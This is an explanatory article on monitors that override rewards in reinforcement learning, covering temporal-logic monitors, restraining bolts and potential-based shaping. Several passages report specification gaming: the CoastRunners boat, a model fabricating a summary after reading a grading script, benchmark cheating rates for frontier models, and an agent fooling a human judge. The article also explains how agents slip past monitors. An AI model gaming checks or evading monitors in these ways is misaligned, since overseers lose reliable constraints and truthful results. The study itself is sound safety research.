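# Letting an external monitor override the reward in reinforcement learning, and how agents game the monitor's penalty

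## Background: rewards, constraints and specification gaming

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward, a number it receives after each action. Designers choose the rule that sets the reward, and they try to make a high total correspond to a job done well. Often they also want the agent never to do certain things. For example, a warehouse robot should stay out of an area where people are working, and a coding assistant should not change the tests that grade its code. One way to impose such a constraint is reward overriding, in which a monitor outside the agent checks its behaviour against an explicit rule and replaces the reward with a fixed penalty when it detects a violation. The weakness of this method is that an agent can learn to avoid the penalty without respecting the constraint.

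### States, actions and returns

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on the subject, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto divide the problem between the agent, which makes the decisions, and the environment, which is everything the agent interacts with. Time moves in steps. At each step the agent observes the current state and picks an action, and one step later it receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. Adalat and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, write an MDP as a list of five items, (S, A, Pr, R, γ):

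- S is the set of states.
- A is the set of actions.
- Pr gives the transitions: for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state.
- R is the reward function, which assigns a number to each move from one state to the next.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that still matters for the future.

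A policy, written π, is a way of behaving: for every state it gives the probability of each action. Many tasks fall naturally into episodes, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze, and each episode ends in a terminal state. The return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones shrunk by the discount factor:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

If γ = 0, only the next reward counts, while if γ = 1, all rewards count equally and the return is a plain sum, which works as long as every episode ends. Because both the environment and the policy can be random, policies are usually judged by their expected return, the average over many runs. An optimal policy, π*, has the highest possible expected return from every starting state. Training uses experience to move the policy towards higher expected return, and the designers' wishes affect the policy only to the extent that R reflects them.

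Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. This includes the calculation of the reward, even when the agent knows exactly how it works. An external monitor is also part of the environment under this definition. The agent still receives one number as its reward at each step, but on some steps the monitor has replaced the original value.

### A delivery robot

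A small invented example illustrates these definitions. A robot has to carry a parcel across a floor divided into cells. Delivery earns +10 and ends the episode. Every step, including the last, earns −1, a common way to teach an agent to hurry. Rewards are not discounted. The designers want the robot never to enter one particular cell, but they left this out of the reward. Two routes lead to the destination.

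| Route | Steps | Rewards in order | Return | Enters the forbidden cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | −1, +9 | 8 | Yes, at step one |
| Permitted | 6 | −1 five times, then +9 | 4 | No |

The optimal policy takes the short route through the forbidden cell, which breaks the constraint. The learning algorithm has worked correctly, and a better one would only have found this route sooner. The robot's return is 4 points lower on the permitted route, so a penalty must reduce the return from the short route by more than 4 points to make the permitted route better.

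### Specification gaming

Sutton and Barto warn against this kind of gap between reward and purpose. Their example is a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, which might find a way to capture them even if that means losing the game. The general name for this problem is specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as "behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

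OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example, an agent trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for progress around it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass for just after they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, its average score was 20 percent higher than that of human players.

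Krakovna and colleagues class the reward for hitting the targets as a shaping reward, which is given on the way to a goal to make learning easier. Shaping rewards can change which policy is optimal unless they take a special form, called potential-based. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the boat's behaviour, and others like it, to a faulty specification of the task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. A stronger algorithm can make the problem worse because it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

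Their notion of a task specification covers the main reward, any auxiliary rewards and the choice of training environment. A monitor's penalty is then also part of the specification, and adding one gives the agent a second thing to game.

### How often current models do it

Much of the recent evidence concerns language models, particularly reasoning models, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. For *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight test settings, three of them coding tasks. They counted an action as gaming if it scored highly but the model's developers or users did not intend it.

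In the data-entry setting, a model had to summarise three articles, but one of the files was empty. The scoring script checked little more than whether each file had an answer of 200 to 500 characters. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the empty file, read the script, and made up a summary for the missing article. In the sales setting, the model was $45,000 short of its quota on the last day of the quarter, and the only valid sale in its inbox was worth $30,024. It could reach the quota only by logging a sale that broke the rules.

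Every frontier model in the study gamed its specification at least sometimes in most of the eight settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least. The researchers also compared four open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning to see what the training contributes. The rate of gaming rose in all four, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. Averaged across models, the increase was 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding settings.

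Some of that increase probably reflects ability more than inclination, because the earlier models often got stuck in complicated settings such as data entry before gaming became possible. The researchers also could not inspect how the frontier models had been trained, so it is unclear whether those models carried over particular exploits that training had rewarded or learned a general style of reasoning that leads to them. Raising a model's reasoning effort had a weaker effect. Every model they compared gamed more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped in three of six cases.

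Directly telling the models not to use the exploit lowered the rate of gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The instruction brought gaming close to zero in the sales setting but helped much less in the coding problems with a faulty test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect such instructions to help less outside the laboratory, because nobody there has a full list of the exploits to forbid. Anyone who writes a rule for a monitor has the same problem.

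Newer models still cheat on some tasks. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks whose wording calls for honest work and, in most cases, planted a lead to a shortcut, such as the location of a file with the answer. Overall rates of cheating ran from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Sol at 71.9%. A model's rate can also vary greatly with the kind of task. GPT-6 Astra's was 100% on menial computation and 0% on software engineering. The security startup Gray Swan has since published much lower rates for some of the latest models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, over 25 scenarios, while Grok 4.7 and several others remained in double figures. At least part of the difference comes from the tests themselves, since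 Claude Opus 5.5 had a lower rate in Gray Swan's test than in *CheatBench*. Phan and colleagues note that a low score on their benchmark means only that the agent did not take the opportunities to cheat that they had planned.

### Constraint, specification and verdict

"The robot broke the rule" can mean several things once a monitor is involved, and it helps to have a separate word for each.

The *intended constraint* is the rule the designers want the agent never to break, whether or not anything can detect a violation. For the delivery robot, the rule is not to enter the forbidden cell.

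The *specification* is the explicit statement that the monitor checks. It might be a logical formula over the robot's position readings or the criterion that a trained classifier applies to camera images.

The *verdict* is what the monitor outputs for a given step or episode: violated or not violated.

Suppose the specification refers to a floor sensor, and the robot crosses the cell along an edge that the sensor does not cover. The robot has broken the intended constraint but satisfied the specification, so the verdict is "not violated". This is called a missed violation. Krakovna and colleagues describe a real case in which a human judge took the monitor's place. An agent that was supposed to learn to grasp an object instead learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the judge.

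The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. AISI had revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms and had checked it against cases that staff identified by hand. It still treats its figures as lower bounds, because the monitor may overlook some attempts. AISI used this monitor only to measure behaviour. When a monitor also controls the reward, the agent still receives any task reward for a violation the monitor misses, and training can reinforce that violation.

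With r for the task reward and ζ (zeta) for the penalty value, the override rule fits on one line:

reward received = r if the verdict is "not violated", ζ if the verdict is "violated".

This rule does not include the intended constraint. On the delivery robot's short route, if the monitor judges step one correctly, the robot receives ζ for that step instead of −1. Whether it still receives +9 at step two depends on how long the override lasts.

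"Reward overriding" is a descriptive label, not an established term. Papers use several other terms, sometimes for rules that differ in important ways. Adalat and Belardinelli write that rewards are "clamped" to ζ, which is zero or negative. After a violation, the agent receives ζ at every step until the episode ends. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes "replacing" the reward with a negative constant, and distinguishes this from the more common practice of adding a constant penalty to the existing reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses "outcome override" for a rule unrelated to violations, which gives a model a fixed score for reaching the correct answer to a mathematics problem, or a known near miss, regardless of the grade for its intermediate steps. Penalties for repetition and bad formatting are then added to that score.

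The word "veto" comes from *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), where it means a partial override. When a detector finds a known exploit in a generated image, the veto sets any positive preference reward for that image to zero but leaves a zero or negative reward unchanged. Applying this veto to each of the delivery robot's steps would have no effect, because the step into the forbidden cell already earns −1. Applying it to the return of the whole episode would reduce the short route's return from 8 to 0, making the permitted route, with a return of 4, the better choice.

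## How a monitor turns a written rule into rewards

The override rule requires a verdict at every step, while the episode is still running, so designers have to turn a sentence such as "never enter this cell" into something a program can check. One well-developed method comes from runtime verification, a field of computer science that checks running programs against formal rules. The method has four stages. A labelling function turns each state into a set of true or false facts. A logical formula expresses the rule in terms of those facts. A small state machine called an automaton tracks the formula as the episode unfolds. Finally, the automaton's state becomes part of the state the agent observes.

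### From states to facts

For the delivery robot, a state might be a set of position readings. The labelling function returns the fact *cell* whenever those readings place the robot inside the forbidden cell, so designers can write the rule about *cell* without mentioning coordinates. Adalat and Belardinelli's monitors work with any learning algorithm and need only a labelling function for the environment. In their version of a standard pole-balancing task, this function returns *balanced* as long as the pole leans no more than 0.209 radians from upright.

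The later stages use only the labelling function's output, so if that function mislabels a state, the verdict can be wrong even when the formula and the automaton are correct.

### Always, eventually and until

The formulas come from linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The version for finite traces, LTLf, suits reinforcement learning because episodes end. A trace is the list of facts that hold at each step of an episode. Three operators do most of the work:

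- *Always p*, written G p, means that p is true at every step from now to the end.
- *Eventually p*, written F p, means that p is true at some step from now on.
- *p until q*, written p U q, means that q becomes true at some step and p is true at every step before it.

The robot's rule is G ¬cell, where ¬ means "not", and its task is F delivered. A fourth operator, X p, means that p is true at the next step. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026), which examines how formulas like these guide training, points out that X p is false at the last step of a trace, whatever p is, because there is no next step.

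The operator "until" (U) requires its second condition to occur eventually. Suppose the designers relax the rule so that the robot may enter the cell once a person has cleared it. A robot that takes the permitted route and never receives clearance would violate the formula ¬cell U clear, even though it followed the rule. The operator "release" (R) doesn't require clearance to arrive. The formula clear R ¬cell is true if the robot stays out of the cell up to and including the step at which clearance arrives, or for the whole episode if it never arrives.

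Adalat and Belardinelli use the same distinction to decide which formulas can trigger an override. They class a formula as a safety formula if it contains no "until" and applies "not" only to basic facts. This also excludes "eventually", which is defined using "until". Once a robot breaks a safety rule such as G ¬cell, nothing it does later can repair the violation. But F delivered is false at every step before delivery, even when nothing has gone wrong, so an override based on it would penalise the robot for not having finished yet.

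### A trace through an automaton

Software can convert any LTLf formula into a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves from one to the next according to the current facts. The automaton for clear R ¬cell has three states:

- *Waiting* is the starting state. If *cell* is true, the automaton moves to *Violated*. If *clear* is true and *cell* is not, it moves to *Cleared*. Otherwise it stays where it is.
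- *Cleared* is permanent. The robot may now enter the cell.
- *Violated* is also permanent.

Here are two episodes in which the robot does the same things in a different order.

| Step | Episode A: facts | Episode A: automaton | Episode B: facts | Episode B: automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Waiting | none | Waiting |
| 2 | clear | Cleared | cell | Violated |
| 3 | cell | Cleared | clear | Violated |
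| 4 | delivered | Cleared | delivered | Violated |

In both episodes the robot receives clearance, enters the cell and delivers the parcel. It breaks the rule only in episode B, because it enters before receiving clearance.

A monitor can give a more informative verdict than "true" or "false". *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) uses four values: permanently satisfied, currently satisfied, currently violated and permanently violated. The value depends on which automaton states are still reachable. *Cleared* counts as permanently satisfied, *Violated* as permanently violated, and *Waiting* as currently satisfied, because the robot has kept the rule so far but could still break it. Before delivery, the formula F delivered is currently violated. Such a monitor reports a permanent violation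 at the first step from which no continuation could satisfy the formula.

Rules about numbers are harder. One of Winkler and colleagues' examples requires a number x to rise at every step and to equal 2 at some point. If x goes from 0 to 3, the rule can no longer be satisfied, because x would have to fall to reach 2. A plain automaton misses this because it treats "x has risen" and "x equals 2" as unrelated facts, so it still allows x to equal 2 later.

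Automata can also become very large, in the worst case doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Winkler and colleagues avoid building the whole automaton by rewriting the formula after each step, leaving only what remains to be checked. For the robot's rule, clearance reduces the formula to "true" and early entry reduces it to "false". In their tests on formulas without arithmetic, this method handled 18% more cases than the automaton method, which ran out of time on large formulas. Where both methods succeeded, the automaton method was about twice as fast.

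### Joining the automaton to the environment

At step 4 in both episodes, the robot makes the same move from the same position. If a violation triggers a permanent override, that move earns the delivery reward in episode A and ζ in episode B. The reward then depends on earlier steps, so the robot's position alone no longer meets the Markov requirement.

The standard solution is to add the automaton's state to the environment's state. The agent then learns over pairs (q, s) from Q × S, where Q is the set of automaton states and S is the set of environment states. For example, a floor with 20 cells and an automaton with three states give 60 pairs. The probability of moving from (q, s) to (q′, s′) is the environment's probability of moving from s to s′ if q′ is the automaton's next state, and zero otherwise. Adalat and Belardinelli, adapting earlier proofs, show that an ordinary policy over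 these pairs can be optimal, so the agent needs no memory of its own to learn a rule that depends on past events.

If the agent cannot observe the automaton's state, its rewards seem to vary at random. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, tested this on a grid where an agent had to visit the letters A, B, C and D in order. Moving to C is correct after A and B but fails the task at any other time. Over 1,000 training episodes, agents that could observe the monitor's state learned to succeed consistently, even without extra rewards for intermediate progress. Agents trained with an earlier system that hides this state did not learn the task reliably.

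A permanent override can penalise permitted behaviour if the monitor's state is hidden from the agent. Runs that kept the rule and runs that broke it may pass through the same cell, and an agent that observes only its position learns one blended value for that cell. This value is too low for the runs that kept the rule and too high for those that broke it.

### Monitors that generate rewards

Researchers built monitors that generate rewards well before they used them to override other rewards. *MOVEMO* (Mallozzi, Pardo and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to find mistakes in a reward function before training begins. The designer draws the reward function as a set of state machines, one for each goal, and uses a program called a model checker to test it against stated requirements. One requirement was that a car more than 10 km/h below its target speed on a straight should always receive a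 negative reward for speed. Once the reward function passes, software converts it into a monitor that runs alongside the agent and issues the rewards.

Mallozzi and colleagues tested the method in a car-racing simulator, using six state machines with 21 states in total. On an empty track, the agent needed an average of 146 episodes to learn to complete 20 laps, compared with 303 under a benchmark reward. It also spent 84% of its time in the centre of the road, compared with 61% under the benchmark. With other cars present, it again learned in fewer episodes, but it was stuck 37% of the time, compared with 30% under the benchmark. The model checker can establish that a bad speed always earns a negative reward, but not that the agent will learn to avoid bad speeds.

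*RMLGym* (Unniyankal, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2023) moved the monitor into a separate process. After each step, the training environment sends the monitor a description of what happened and receives one of four verdicts. The reward constructor then converts the verdict into a number. In one sample configuration, "true" becomes 1, "false" becomes −1 and the two undecided verdicts become 0. The verdict determines the whole reward, so there is no separate task reward to override.

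The rules in RMLGym are written in the Runtime Monitoring Language, which can store values and count. It can therefore express rules that a finite automaton cannot check, such as that B occurs exactly as often as A, however often A occurs. RMLGym hid the monitor's state in the letter experiment, and Donnelly and colleagues built a successor that makes it visible. In another of their tests, the agent read a number from 1 to 10 and then had to visit the letter D that many times. It learned the task for every number tested, while two comparison methods failed above 3, the highest number for which the researchers had defined their machines. A monitor that can count without limit may have infinitely many states, however, and standard table-based learning is then no longer guaranteed to converge.

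### Restraining bolts

In all of these systems, the same people could design both the agent and the monitor. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019) considered an authority that imposes rules on an agent built by someone else. The name comes from a *Star Wars* device that restricts what a droid can do.

The authority that sets the rule and the agent observe different features of the world. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party, and it observes its own position and the locations of items and people. The authority wants each guest to receive exactly one drink and one snack, and no minor to receive alcohol. Checking this requires knowing each guest's identity, age and what they have already received, none of which the robot observes. The monitor checks the rule with its own sensors and sends the robot only a reward and the current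 state of the automaton that tracks the rule.

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the robot can learn an optimal policy from its own features and the automaton's state, without a model of how its features relate to the authority's. One step of the proof assumes that knowing the authority's current features would not improve the robot's predictions of what happens next. This assumption is demanding, because a robot that observes nothing correlated with age cannot tell that a guest is a minor before it serves the drink.

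The bolt adds its reward to the task reward, so the authority has to know roughly how large the task rewards are to scale the bolt's reward to match.

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) applied bolts to social and legal norms and found a problem with rewarding compliance. Many norms are conditional, such as "if you are at a tree, do not take wood". An agent satisfies this norm at every step it spends away from trees. If the bolt gives a reward for each step on which the formula is true, the agent can collect more reward by making the episode last longer. In the paper's experiments, agents got stuck in cycles for this reason.

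In a small worked example, a travelling merchant collects wood and ore to sell at a market. When attacked, the merchant can either fight and continue the journey or keep making hopeless attempts to escape. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for compliance must be above 103.1 to make obeying the norm better than taking the wood, but below 60.0 to make finishing the journey better than stalling, so no single reward meets both conditions.

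Neufeld and colleagues instead wrote formulas that describe violations, such as F (at_tree ∧ extract), where ∧ means "and", and attached a negative reward to each. Their labels cover the agent's actions as well as states, because norms often forbid an act rather than a place. For most kinds of norm, the automaton resets after a violation, so another violation brings another penalty. In one test with a rule against entering dangerous areas, the merchant had to cross the first such area but could avoid the second, and it did. Without the reset, it would have had no reason to avoid the second area, because it would have been penalised either way.

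The researchers still set the size of each penalty by trial and error. A follow-up paper, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025), treats each norm as a separate objective, partly because this tuning made it hard to rank norms by importance. Other researchers use temporal logic to block forbidden actions outright.

### The composite override

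Adalat and Belardinelli go further than adding a penalty. In their method, designers supply a list of pairs (φᵢ, ρᵢ), each consisting of a formula and a weight. One monitor tracks each formula and multiplies its current value, vᵢ, by the weight. The reward at step t is then:

- rₜ = ζ, if the agent has violated any safety formula at step t or earlier
- rₜ = ρ₁v₁ + ρ₂v₂ + … + ρₙvₙ, otherwise

How low ζ should be depends on how much reward the agent could gain by violating the rule. The formulas also define the task, so the sum in the second line replaces the environment's original reward. Adalat and Belardinelli argue that earlier work on temporal-logic rewards overlooked that a safety rule can cancel every other reward.

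The delivery robot's original rewards fit this scheme. The pair (F delivered, 10) gives 10 for the delivery, and an always-true formula with weight −1 subtracts 1 at each step. The rule G ¬cell can have weight 0, so that it adds no reward but can still trigger the override. On the short route, the robot breaks the rule at step one and receives ζ at both steps, for a return of 2ζ. This is never above 0, while the permitted route still returns 4. If the override applied only at the step of the violation, the robot would keep the +9 from the delivery step. With ζ = 0, the short route would then return 9 and remain the better choice.

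Adalat and Belardinelli intend the rule to cover both failures that end the episode immediately and failures after which the agent can continue, such as a self-driving car running a red light. In the first case, the override lasts for one step. In the second, the permanent override stops the agent from recovering a positive return.

The drawback is that later behaviour no longer affects the reward at each step, so a merchant under a permanent override would lose no further reward by entering the second dangerous area. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also assumes that no later action can repair a safety violation, but at each step it applies an additive penalty proportional to how far the agent is currently violating the rule. An agent that has entered a forbidden area can therefore reduce its later penalties by leaving, which it cannot do when every remaining step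 gives a reward of ζ.

### True-or-false and graded monitors

A Boolean monitor treats each formula as either true or false, and gives a reward equal to the formula's weight only while the formula is true. With the formula F delivered, the robot gets no reward until the parcel arrives. Rewards this rare make learning slow, because the agent has little information about which of its earlier actions helped.

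Adalat and Belardinelli's main contribution is a graded monitor, in which facts and formulas take values from 0 to 1. "Not p" has the value 1 − p. "And" takes the lower of two values, and "or" takes the higher. "Always" takes the lowest value so far, and "eventually" takes the highest. In the pole-balancing task, *balanced* falls steadily from 1 when the pole is upright to 0 at the limit of 0.209 radians. If the pole leans by 0.05, then 0.15, then 0.05 radians again, *balanced* takes the values 0.76, 0.28 and 0.76, while G *balanced* ("always balanced") takes the values 0.76, 0.28 and 0.28. The monitor only has to store a few running minimums and maximums, so its size grows linearly with the length of the formula.

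Grading seems to help most in tasks with continuous movement, such as Acrobot, in which the agent swings a two-part pendulum up to a target height. Average task completion was 4.84% with the Boolean monitor, 94.77% with the graded monitor and 99.07% with the environment's hand-written reward. But the graded specification also included a formula that rewarded upward speed, so grading may not account for the whole difference.

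### Results in three safety gridworlds

Three of the twelve test environments come from a set of small grids that DeepMind designed to test safe behaviour:

- In Island Navigation, the agent has to reach a goal without entering the water, which ends the episode.
- In Conveyor Belt, it has to push a vase off a moving belt before the vase falls and breaks.
- In Sokoban, it has to reach a goal without pushing a box into a position from which it cannot be recovered.

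Adalat and Belardinelli trained agents with tabular Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the return for every action in every state. For each environment and type of reward, they carried out 500 training runs of 2,000 episodes, with at most 100 steps per episode and a discount factor of 0.9. They measured task completion on a scale from 0 to 100% at the end of each episode. The agent never received this score. Adalat and Belardinelli report these averages:

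| Environment | Hand-written reward | Boolean monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Island Navigation | 96.81% | 76.37% | 76.72% |
| Conveyor Belt | 60.96% | 27.1% | 28.70% |
| Sokoban | 50.23% | 52.00% | 53.15% |

The hand-written reward did much better in two environments, and the monitors did slightly better in Sokoban. Grading made little difference in any environment. This is unsurprising in Island Navigation, where both monitors used the same true-or-false facts. Adalat and Belardinelli also note that distance to the goal can mislead an agent on a small grid by drawing it towards an obstacle. The margins of error are at most 0.1 percentage points, but all 500 runs used the same arrangement of objects, so the results may not carry over to other layouts.

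These percentages are averages over all the training episodes, so they do not measure how well the fully trained agents behave. The agent starts by choosing every action at random, and the share of random actions is then repeatedly multiplied by 0.9985. If this happens once per episode, nearly a third of all actions during training are random.

The percentages also don't count violations. In Island Navigation, an episode scores 0 if the agent enters the water and otherwise scores according to how close the agent ends up to the goal. An average of 76% could come from an agent that usually reaches the goal but sometimes enters the water, or from one that never enters the water but stops short of the goal.

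In Conveyor Belt, the agent has only four or five steps to save the vase, and the episode continues if it fails. A broken vase is a permanent violation, so the agent then receives ζ for every remaining step, up to about 95 of them, and learns nothing from those steps about how to save the vase.

The weights may explain the low scores in Island Navigation. The Boolean specification gives G ¬in_water a weight of 100 and F at_goal a weight of 50, and it subtracts 1 for each step. Read literally, it gives the agent a reward of 99 for every step it stays out of the water, which is a return of about 990 over 100 steps with a discount factor of 0.9. Stepping onto the goal gives a reward of 149, and if this ends the episode, the agent gets no further rewards. An agent could then follow the safety rule perfectly and get a higher return by never finishing the task, which is the same flaw that Neufeld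 and colleagues found in the original restraining bolts.

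## How overriding differs from reward shaping

Reward shaping also changes the rewards an agent receives during training, but designers use it to help the agent learn an optimal policy for the original task faster. They use an override to make a different policy optimal. The best-known theorem about shaping is that potential-based shaping never changes which policy is optimal. This makes it useful for teaching a task, but it also means that potential-based shaping cannot enforce a constraint that the optimal policy breaks.

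### The policy-invariance theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which changes to a reward function leave the optimal policies as they were. Their answer uses a potential function, Φ (phi), which assigns a number to every state. A designer might make Φ high near the goal and low far from it. The shaping reward for a move from state s to state s′ is then

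F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

and the agent trains on r + F instead of r. The theorem has two halves:

- If F has this form, the optimal policies with the shaping reward are the same as the optimal policies without it, whatever potential the designer chooses.
- If F does not have this form, there are environments in which adding it changes which policy is optimal.

Under the second half of the theorem, an extra reward must be potential-based only if it has to preserve the optimal policy in every environment. Other extra rewards can still preserve it in a particular environment. Suppose the delivery robot loses 1 point for entering the forbidden cell. This penalty is not potential-based, but the short route still beats the permitted one by 7 to 4, so the optimal policy stays the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by describing all the changes that preserve the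 optimal policies of a particular task.

### Why the shaping rewards cancel

The proof adds up the shaping rewards over an episode. Take an episode of three moves, through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. With discounting, the shaping rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Only the two ends remain: γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. For an episode of T moves, the total is

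γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Müller and Kudenko (2025) give the intuition in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that each move takes back the potential the previous move added. If the final state has a potential of 0, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot influence where it starts, so shaping shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. Klassen (2016) notes in the seminar slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal for the same reason.

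Suppose the designers try to keep the delivery robot out of the forbidden cell by giving that cell a potential of −100. The starting cell has a potential of 5, and every other cell has 0.

| Route | Task rewards | Shaping rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −1, +9 | −105, +100 | 3 |
| Permitted | −1 five times, then +9 | −5, then 0 five times | −1 |

The robot loses 105 points when it enters the cell and gains 100 when it leaves. Both routes' returns fall by 5, the short route's from 8 to 3 and the other's from 4 to −1, so the short route is still better by 4 points. Giving the cell a potential of −1,000,000 would produce the same two returns.

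### Conditions

The guarantee depends on what happens to the last term, γᵀΦ(s_T). *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that in a task that never ends, this term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In a task with episodes, the standard solution is to set the potential to 0 in every terminal state. Without discounting, every policy must also eventually reach the end of an episode, according to Klassen's slides.

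The condition on terminal states is easy to break by accident. For example, the robot's floor might also have a charging dock two steps from the start, and docking might end the episode without a delivery. Without shaping, docking returns −2. If the designers give the dock a potential of 20 and the starting cell a potential of 0, the robot gains 20 points by docking, and no later move subtracts them because the episode is over. The return from docking becomes 18, which is higher than the return from delivering the parcel.

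If the only task reward is for reaching the goal and terminal potentials are zero, every episode that misses the goal has the same return, however close the agent came. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore deliberately allows non-zero potentials in terminal states, giving up the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same in exchange for a stronger effect on learning speed.

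The original theorem also assumes that the potential stays fixed during training. Later work relaxed this assumption. According to Bahrpeyma, the potential can change between steps if each shaping reward uses the old state's potential at the time the agent left it and the new state's potential at the time the agent reached it.

### Faster learning, same best policy

A designer needs a penalty only if the best policy for the task would otherwise break the constraint. Potential-based shaping keeps that policy optimal, so it can only affect how training reaches it.

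Wiewiora made this precise in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* for methods that keep an estimate of the return for each action in each state. A learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose initial estimates equal the potential. Giving the forbidden cell a potential of −100 is therefore like starting the robot with an estimate of −100 for every action there. The robot may avoid the cell for a while, but if it keeps exploring, experience will correct the estimate. The equivalence is exact for tables of estimates but does not automatically extend to neural networks.

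*Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) tested shaping based on a logical formula that the optimal policy has to violate. The shaped agents still learned the optimal policy, and did so faster than agents without shaping. Agents that could not take actions violating the formula failed to learn that policy. The researchers called such a formula "imperfect advice", and learning to violate it is a good result when it is only advice. If the formula had been a safety rule, the shaped agents would have learned to break it sooner than agents without shaping.

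Shaping can also make an agent less safe while it is learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross a small grid divided by a line of lava with a single gap. Stepping into the lava ended the episode with no reward. The agents saw only a small area around them. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest safe path. With the larger of two fields of view, ten training runs for each condition gave these averages:

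| Shaping | Final success rate | Early training episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 22.5% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 28.9% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 53.3% |

The shortest-path potential sped up learning because it led agents through the gap, which unshaped agents often failed to find. Both potentials increased deaths early in training. Lava is a terminal state, so its potential must be 0, while the potential everywhere else on the way to the goal is negative. With the straight-line potential, an agent halfway to the goal gets a shaping reward of about 0.5 for stepping into the lava but at most about 0.12 for a step towards the goal. These differences cancel over a whole episode, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent that has barely started learning is easily drawn towards the larger immediate reward.

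Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the straight-line potential in cells next to the lava. Learning was no faster, and 56.3% of early episodes still ended in lava.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that a finite training run will find the best policy. On a second grid, with a wall instead of lava and a smaller field of view, three of ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned the task, while all ten runs without shaping learned it. The researchers tested one explanation for the failures and found it insufficient.

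### Shaping that changes the best policy

Other kinds of shaping reward can turn an agent away from its task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they say they first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned rewards on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

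Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. The agent loses 1 point for each move along the row and gains 100 for reaching the goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal. Moving forward then gains 2 points and moving back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1 point. Without discounting, an agent that repeats this for long enough gets more points than it would by going straight to the goal. A potential that rises by 3 at each position prevents this. Moving forward still gains 2 points, but moving back now loses 4, so a round trip loses 2 points, as it did before shaping.

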